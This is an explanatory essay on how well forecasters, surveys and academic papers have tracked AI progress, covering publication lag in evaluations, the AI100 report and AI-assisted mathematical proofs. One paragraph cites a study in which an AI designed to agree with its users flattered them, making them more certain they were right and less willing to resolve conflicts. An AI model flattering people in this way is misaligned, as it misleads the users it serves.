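The researchers in the AI Impacts survey know how AI works, but many have never used an unreleased frontier model. Portfolio notes that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because it draws its names from venues where those companies now publish less.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical than company staff about explosive growth. Company staff have access to more information, so their view may be more accurate. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and once there, they have a financial interest in its success.

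The same kind of selection happens among academics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI expected transformative AI earlier than people at two general AI conferences did. Presumably, people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to attend a conference about it.

Executives have the strongest incentive to promise fast progress, since they have to raise money. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it would write 90% of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions,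 so this isn't a fair sample of what executives expect. Some of the predictions were also wrong only about timing. Claude was writing over 90% of the code at Anthropic by September 2026.

Superforecasters have less to gain from either answer, and they have a reputation for accuracy to protect. But they earned it mostly on political questions, where it is often right to assume that things will stay roughly as they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace. AI forecasting specialists said 20% and superforecasters 8%. On Epoch AI's index, the pace had already more than doubled after September 2024, so a tripling no longer looks remote.

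### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
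|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

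The forecasters did well on benchmarks, but the FrontierMath result overstates their accuracy. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later participants gave higher forecasts, which raised the overall median to 40%.

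Epoch AI was most struck by revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The starting value of $4.7 billion was out of date, but correcting it wouldn't close the gap, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling even the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion. Forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern about AI. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same overall as those who didn't, so forecasting benchmarks well over one year is weak evidence of who is right about the longer term.

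LEAP's panel did worse at forecasting capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared its forecasts and his own with 18 months of results. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, a higher score than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in Wave 4, the experts also forecast a coding score for 2030 that AI matched soon after the survey closed.

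AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly all forecasters. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous problems in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them. LEAP's experts had given a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2027, and Todd had given 7%. One event can't prove a 10% forecast wrong, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. But the survey's median of 2054 now looks very late.

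Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what executives expected in six months took six to 18 months. He chose which forecasts to compare and had himself argued for fast progress, so the ranking calls for some caution. The order may also be changing. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, and in Wave 8 the superforecasters' dates for several milestones were earlier than the experts'.

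The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show how people can follow a trend for a few months and then abandon it. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, or one doubling about every seven months. But the median date for eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so progress would have to slow to one doubling in two and a half years or more. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or few of them may have compared the two answers. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

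In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon (at 50% success) by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she thought more than 100 hours was likely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she explains that she had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. During 2025 the time horizon had doubled every three and a half months, and extrapolating that rate would have given 54 hours. Todd made the same mistake in early 2025, when he placed his forecasts between the old trend and the faster one that had just begun.

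Opus 4.6 had reached half of the 24-hour time horizon that Cotra forecast, with ten months left. It had also solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once in six attempts, which was further evidence that her forecast was too low. Her revised figure may never be properly tested, because METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. He may have overestimated revenue, however. He predicted that the leading companies' annualised revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI were at about $140 billion together in late November. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion, which the two companies passed by July.

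### AI 2027 and its authors' changes of mind

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI learns to automate coding in 2027, speeds up its own development and far exceeds human ability within the year. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but the most likely year can come before the total chance reaches 50%. For example, if the chance is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

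The AI 2027 scenario includes enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. Most of the scenario's descriptions of events were more accurate than its numbers.

The results differed a lot between measures. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' model but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was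 helping in early 2025.

The overall grade depends on how the authors combined these results. They averaged within categories first so that computing power, which accounted for 7 of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. A plain average of all 15 would have given a higher grade, 75%. Outsiders might have weighted the categories differently, but the authors are unlikely to have chosen this method to flatter themselves, since it lowered their grade.

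The authors lengthened their own timelines at the end of December 2025, and project leader Daniel Kokotajlo gave "around 2030" as his new estimate, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Three months later they shortened them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

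New data explain only part of that change. The three authors had added METR's latest results and adopted a faster doubling time, but Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need, from three years to one. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time, which is perhaps a third of the shift. He lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is a reasonable response to evidence but hard for anyone else to check.

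By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's assessment of Anthropic followed, and five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They calculated that AI was now speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

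Zvi disagreed about the date, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought the update was overdue, writing that forecasters should have taken the companies' own accounts seriously months earlier. His complaint has some merit, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing signs of acceleration since the summer. But readers had good reason to wait for someone other than the companies to look at the data.

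The November forecast relies heavily on METR's judgement that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were a factor of 1.3, in which case AI alone would account for a factor of only about 1.24.

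## Why do published papers often describe older AI?

The newest AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026 but reports what researchers thought in December 2024. Academic tests of AI have a similar delay. By publication, the models tested are usually well behind the best available, a gap known as publication lag. This happens because research and peer review take time, and because researchers often start with a model that is already behind.

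### Where the time goes

AI companies replace their model families every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026). Suppose a hospital team plans a trial in June 2024 and picks GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the month before. At those rates, the results would be published between mid-2025 and mid-2026, after OpenAI had replaced the model at least once.

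| Step | Finished | Age of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model and planning the trial | June 2024 | 1 month |
| Ethics approval and recruitment | January 2025 | 8 months |
| Running the trial | July 2025 | 14 months |
| Analysis and writing | September 2025 | 16 months |
| Peer review and publication | March 2026 | 22 months |

The team started with a new model and had no long delays, but reasoning models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all came out before it published its paper. It couldn't easily have switched to a reasoning model partway through, because doctors earlier and later in the trial would then have used different tools. If a review article cites the trial in 2027, its readers will learn about a model that is roughly three years old.

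The six months for peer review and publication are about typical, judging by the estimate *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used for papers on language models. Researchers can avoid that wait by posting a preprint, a paper that hasn't been through peer review.

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles, and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a newer public version. One article came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old.

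Even a preprint can describe older AI if its tests were run long before it was posted. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were at least 455 days old. Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety and put the paper together in two days with help from GPT-5.6, so these figures illustrate the problem but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### How far behind are the tested models?

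A model's age is only a rough guide to its capability, because companies often sell strong and weak models of the same age. Gringras and Salahshoor of Harvard instead measured the lag in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303. They used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For 12,668 of these, they could calculate the gap between the strongest model tested and the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

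The median gap was 10.45 points in the latest version of the audit, from September 2026, and 10.85 in an earlier version. The newer figure is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the gap is about nine months of progress.

About 17% of papers tested the best model available, while a quarter tested one at least 16.7 points behind it. GPT-4o was the most common main model in papers from early 2026, when it was nearly two years old, and GPT-4, from March 2023, came second. The audit classed the main model in another 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026 as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 33 of those papers named such a model. Most of the others used only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version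 from each paper's date, the median gap for the whole audit fell to 9.01 points, so vague naming doesn't explain most of the gap.

The gap between the frontier and the models in papers also widened by 4.07 points a year. Going by Epoch's rates before and after September 2024, the frontier rose by roughly 10 points a year over the period of the audit, so the models in papers improved by only about 6. A reader who relied on papers alone would have seen AI improving at perhaps 60% of its real speed.

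Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their audit's search found about 60% of the relevant papers on the topics they checked. The papers it missed don't seem to have used newer models, so including them probably wouldn't have narrowed the gap.

### How much is peer review to blame?

To work out how much of the gap comes from slow publication, we need to know when researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text the audit could check for a test date included one. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding.

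For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Assumed delay between testing and publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

In the 746 papers that gave a usable test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful and choose better models. But 3.52 is very close to the result for a one-year delay, so perhaps most researchers test fairly good models and then take about twice as long to publish as the audit assumes. Slow research and publication would then explain more of the problem, and the choice of weak models would explain less of it.

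The top row is the best guide to how far behind a paper is on the day it comes out. The best model available by then is about 15 points ahead of the one in the paper, which is equal to a little over a year of progress at the recent rate.

An earlier version of *Frontier Lag* attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer review. Gringras and Salahshoor dropped that estimate in the September version. They now say the share can't be calculated from their data, because the comparisons use different dates and partly different papers. There is therefore also no reliable figure for the share that comes from choosing weaker models.

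Researchers do choose weaker models. In 4,014 papers, the developer had released a stronger model in the same family within 90 days of the tested one, and it was available by the time of the test. The stronger model led by a median of 12.63 points, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart in the audit's data. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart. Using that date excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

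Cost is one likely reason for these choices. Gringras and Salahshoor write that testing a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per word processed as testing a cheaper model from the same company. An experiment that costs $300 with the cheaper model could cost $3,000 to $30,000 with the frontier model, which is a lot for a research group without a grant for it. For their own audit, they had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it cost about 7% as much.

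### Why medical trials are so far behind

Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked at 11,628 records on language models in medicine, published from January 2023 to June 2026. About half named a model in the title or abstract. For these, they measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication. The mean gap rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

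Some increase was inevitable, because there were hardly any old chatbots to test in early 2023. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean would have reached about 33 months. They did move to newer models, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that this offset only 56% of the ageing.

The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint tested one released three months earlier. Only 84 of the 11,628 records were randomised trials, and half of those that named a model didn't specify the version. Of the 678 records on medical agents, just seven came from trials or other studies with a comparably strong design.

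Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the use of older models in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still being updated, trials used models no older than those in other studies.

This is weak evidence against slowness as a cause. A team that picked GPT-3.5 for a trial in early 2023 was using a current model, but OpenAI stopped updating it while the team was still working. The trial would then count as a study of a discontinued family because it was slow. The comparison with families still under development includes only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also seem to have assumed that researchers used a recent release of whatever family they named. Studies of GPT-4 had a median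 lag of one quarter, even though the original GPT-4 dates from March 2023. When they assumed instead that each study used the earliest release, the lag grew about twice as fast.

One useful suggestion is to design trials so that researchers can replace the model during the study. The trial would then test a way of working with AI, such as having a model check every diagnosis, rather than a single product.

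### Missing settings

Many recent models can reason before answering, search the web or run code, and results depend on which of these the researchers switched on, so a model's name alone doesn't tell readers what was tested. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Among papers on models that could use tools, only 5.6% of full texts stated whether the model had access to them. Only 36 of the 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied.

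To illustrate how much this could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and made the setup worse in nine steps, for example by using older models and taking away tools. The score fell to 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured ones all involve switching to another model. The size of the total drop is therefore a guess, but there is no doubt that the worse setup lowers the score.

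### Claims about "AI" in the present tense

A 2024 result for GPT-4o stays true of GPT-4o, but it can mislead when a paper presents it as a claim about AI in general. Iacono contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". Both sentences describe the same experiment, but a new release can make the second one false.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a whole rather than about the model tested. The odds of an abstract doing this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Someone who reads in an abstract that language models fail at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with reasoning turned off.

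The next table shows how far the frontier would have advanced as the models in these studies aged, if the best time horizon doubled every 131 days, the rate METR found for models since 2023.

| Type of study | Median age of newest model | Growth of the best time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints (Iacono) | 56 days | 1.3 times |
| Medical preprints (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 3 months | 1.6 times |
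| Journal articles (Iacono) | 395 days | 8 times |
| Randomised medical trials (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 21 months | 29 times |

METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, so a diagnosis model won't have improved 29-fold in ways that matter to patients. A new model may score barely higher on a test that older models had nearly mastered. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

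Still, papers probably understate what AI can do now, mainly through their negative results. If a 2024 model could pass an exam, its successors usually can too, so positive results mostly stay correct as models improve. Negative results become unreliable, because a 2024 model's failure is weak evidence about a model released two years later. Researchers don't seem to be causing this by picking bad models to get bad results. Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions had not tested models significantly further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

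Some errors instead overstate what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 audit by Balloccu and colleagues of 255 studies that used ChatGPT. The audit found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a single year. A company that later trained on these samples would get scores that were too high. But leaked questions inflate results on particular tests, and a paper that tested GPT-4 still doesn't describe GPT-5.

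### What slow research is good for

METR discovered how badly programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed only because it assigned tasks at random and timed the work. That finding still holds, although the size of the slowdown in that first trial is now out of date.

Iacono makes a similar distinction. Accuracy scores, rankings and statements that AI "can" or "can't" do something may change with the next release. Patterns of error sometimes persist even when scores improve. Findings about how people learn from AI, trust it or fit it into their work often stay valid longer, though they still depend partly on the model.

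Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two experiments whose results may outlast the models they used. In the first, published in *Nature* in 2025, the share of people who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12% when they could hand a task to an AI and give it a general goal, such as making more money. In the second, published in *Science* in 2026, talking to an AI designed to agree with its users made people more certain that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts, and they preferred its answers. A more capable model wouldn't obviously change either result, since both concern how people behave when a machine makes cheating easier or flatters them.

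Journals can also improve reporting. Ko and colleagues found that 51% of 159 medical papers from leading journals gave the date on which researchers had queried the model. Gringras and Salahshoor, who cite that result, found the date in 28% of their own, broader sample of medical papers. But a journal can't add a newer model to a finished trial. Researchers would have to run part of the study again, and only three of the 40 studies in Iacono's sample had clearly done so.

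### Stanford's AI100 report

Scholars who summarise the whole field have to rely on this literature, and they need time to agree on what it means. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, publishes such a summary every five years. Its panels return to the same 12 questions each time (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the 12-person panel for the third report, which came out on 10 November 2026.

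The panel credits the main advances since 2021 to scaling, or building AI with ever more data and computing power, but thinks this approach is now reaching its limits. New high-quality data is running short and computing power for frontier models has become too expensive, so the panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

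The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects just as many surprises in the next five if that pace continues. It doesn't say that progress is slowing, though that headline could easily give that impression. Epoch AI's data also suggest that a shift to reasoning needn't slow progress, since reasoning models have improved faster than other models. Chips would still be needed after such a shift, because a model that reasons for longer uses more computing power per answer. METR was more optimistic about the next 12 months, at least for Anthropic, though it wasn't confident.

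The panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that it found no sign of AI's effect in national economic data or in companies' returns. This fits the survey in which 89% of executives saw no effect on their firms' productivity. The panel's conclusion is about economic return rather than what AI can do.

The panel's evidence is fairly recent by academic standards. It includes Stanford Digital Economy Lab data up to June 2026 on the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs where AI already does part of the work. Their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less affected jobs. Infobae adds that the panel also cites weaker results. A 2026 Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people in such jobs but no rise in unemployment, and research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours.

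Stanford's AI Index began as part of AI100, but its 2026 edition describes much faster progress. According to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, the edition finds that AI capability is "accelerating, not plateauing". According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026), it also reports productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or negative effects on tasks that need more judgement.

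The two publications differ mainly because the Index tracks benchmark scores from year to year, while AI100 examines what produced the gains and whether they have brought benefits. Both can be right about productivity, because a company's support staff can get 14% more done without any visible effect on the national economy. Publication lag doesn't explain the difference, because the more cautious report is also the more recent.

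Evidence that shows faster progress is also not always more accurate. According to The Decoder, the Index reports that the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Epoch AI recorded only 80.9% at the end of 2025, and Gringras and Salahshoor took 80.8% as the best published result in April 2026. The Index may have used a different scale, but anyone who took its figure literally would think that coding agents had improved about twice as much as they had.

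The AI100 panel wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." METR had published its assessment of Anthropic only five days before the report, almost certainly too late for the panel to consider. On the usual schedule, the next AI100 report will appear in 2031.

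## What can a single success or failure prove?

News of a striking result can spread within hours, so it avoids the delays that make papers and panel reports out of date, but a single case can mislead in other ways. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an employee had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claude failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Scientific American reasonably wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved", but 102 days after Anthropic's post, one of the company's mathematicians released a proof he had found with Claude.

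One success proves that something is possible, at least with the help and equipment used that time. One failure proves only that a particular system failed in a particular set-up. Neither gives a success rate unless we know how many attempts there were. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of solving each problem it tries, independently of the others. Its chance of solving at least one of *n* problems is

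1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system has a 1% chance of solving each problem, a company that tries it on 300 problems has a 95% chance of at least one success to announce, while a mathematician who tries it on one problem has a 99% chance of seeing it fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single failure rules out only success rates above 95%. It would take about 300 failures in a row to rule out rates above 1%.

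The success also has to be real. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems, had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. This was useful evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, but not that it could do new mathematics.

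### The Unique Games Conjecture

A year later, OpenAI had much better evidence. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

A unique game is a puzzle in which each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the links. The unique games conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints, but not all, can be satisfied together from puzzles in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

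This matters because many practical problems are too hard to solve exactly, so computer scientists look for good approximations. One such problem is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher share is NP-hard.

OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the new proofs yet. He quoted messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it, and she said many of its citations were irrelevant.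 But she also said the proof relied on a completely new and bizarre construction.

A single clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that AI cannot do something. Moshkovitz's description of the construction sounds like a counterexample to the common view that language models cannot come up with genuinely new ideas. In February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* that he had seen no plausible example of a language model doing so, and he thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'".

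The proof doesn't show that the other results in the release are correct. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a wrong sign in one had spread to two others, and revised 14 more. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean version.

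### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If that is true, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to the value given by a known formula.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a four-page note and a 17-million-line proof in Lean. No person could check that much code in a reasonable time, but the Lean community certified it in a day. They had to establish, among other things, that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, since a valid proof of a subtly different statement would be worthless. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools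 matched the theorem to the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

The checkers also had to confirm that every step followed from the ones before. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists their precautions. They ran several programs, some written in different languages, so that a bug in one wouldn't go unnoticed. Two of the programs came with formal proofs that they could never accept an incorrect argument. The checkers also worked from an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

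All this makes the theorem about as certain as mathematics gets, but it doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge, an expert, had already worked on several major AI-assisted proofs. By his own account, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try it, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. So the proof shows what a strong mathematician and an unreleased model could do together, but it doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone.

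OpenAI made the stronger claim that nearly every paper in its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company didn't release the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Lean can't settle this question because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not how it was produced.

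### From cases to a success rate

In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing mathematics problems and said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. However, Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* records that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems and failed.

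In September, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an independent group of mathematicians called AGMAI, recommended that a company releasing many results at once also publish how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its models had failed to solve. OpenAI followed some of this advice in its October release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%.

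This success rate is much more informative than a list of triumphs, but it is based on OpenAI's own list of problems. Those 4,000 problems may have been easier or more obscure than the ones mathematicians care about most. Some were so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model had generated them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which would let outsiders judge how hard the list was.

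A success rate of 9% would be useless for, say, a medical diagnosis, because a doctor couldn't tell which 9% to believe. In mathematics a computer can throw away the failures. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost of a result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts cost the same, each of the 372 families took about 32 hours:

3 × 4,000 / 372 ≈ 32

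That is very cheap for a question that specialists may have worked on for years. So in fields where a program can check the answers, rare successes are strong evidence of a useful capability. They are much weaker evidence about fields where an expert must judge each answer. Even in mathematics, a program can fully check only results that have a formal version, and experts have to read the rest.

A fairer way to estimate a success rate is to choose the problems before anyone tries them. First Proof, a project by university mathematicians, tests AI on research questions in this way. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system got six or seven of ten right in June. With only ten questions, six right answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a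 larger set of 68 Erdős problems that were all open in August 2026. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's claim about GPT-5, chose the problems. Each AI system has a fixed budget, and every solution must be written in Lean.

### How much should one proof change a forecast?

In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged that no single AI result was yet a world-beating breakthrough. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in September it solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for fluid flow. Even after that, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by year's end, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated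 that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Suppose someone was evenly split between two views of AI, one that gave another Millennium proof a 10% chance in 2026 and one that gave it 50%. The proof was five times as likely on the second view, so by Bayes' rule the odds move from even to 5 to 1 in favour of that view. Such a large change from a single case is legitimate here because people had named the problem and put odds on it beforehand. Someone who searches afterwards for the year's most impressive AI result should change their mind much less, because they will always find one.

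In his post, Zvi similarly argues that people could reasonably ask of earlier proofs whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That objection is much harder to make about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had singled out for decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

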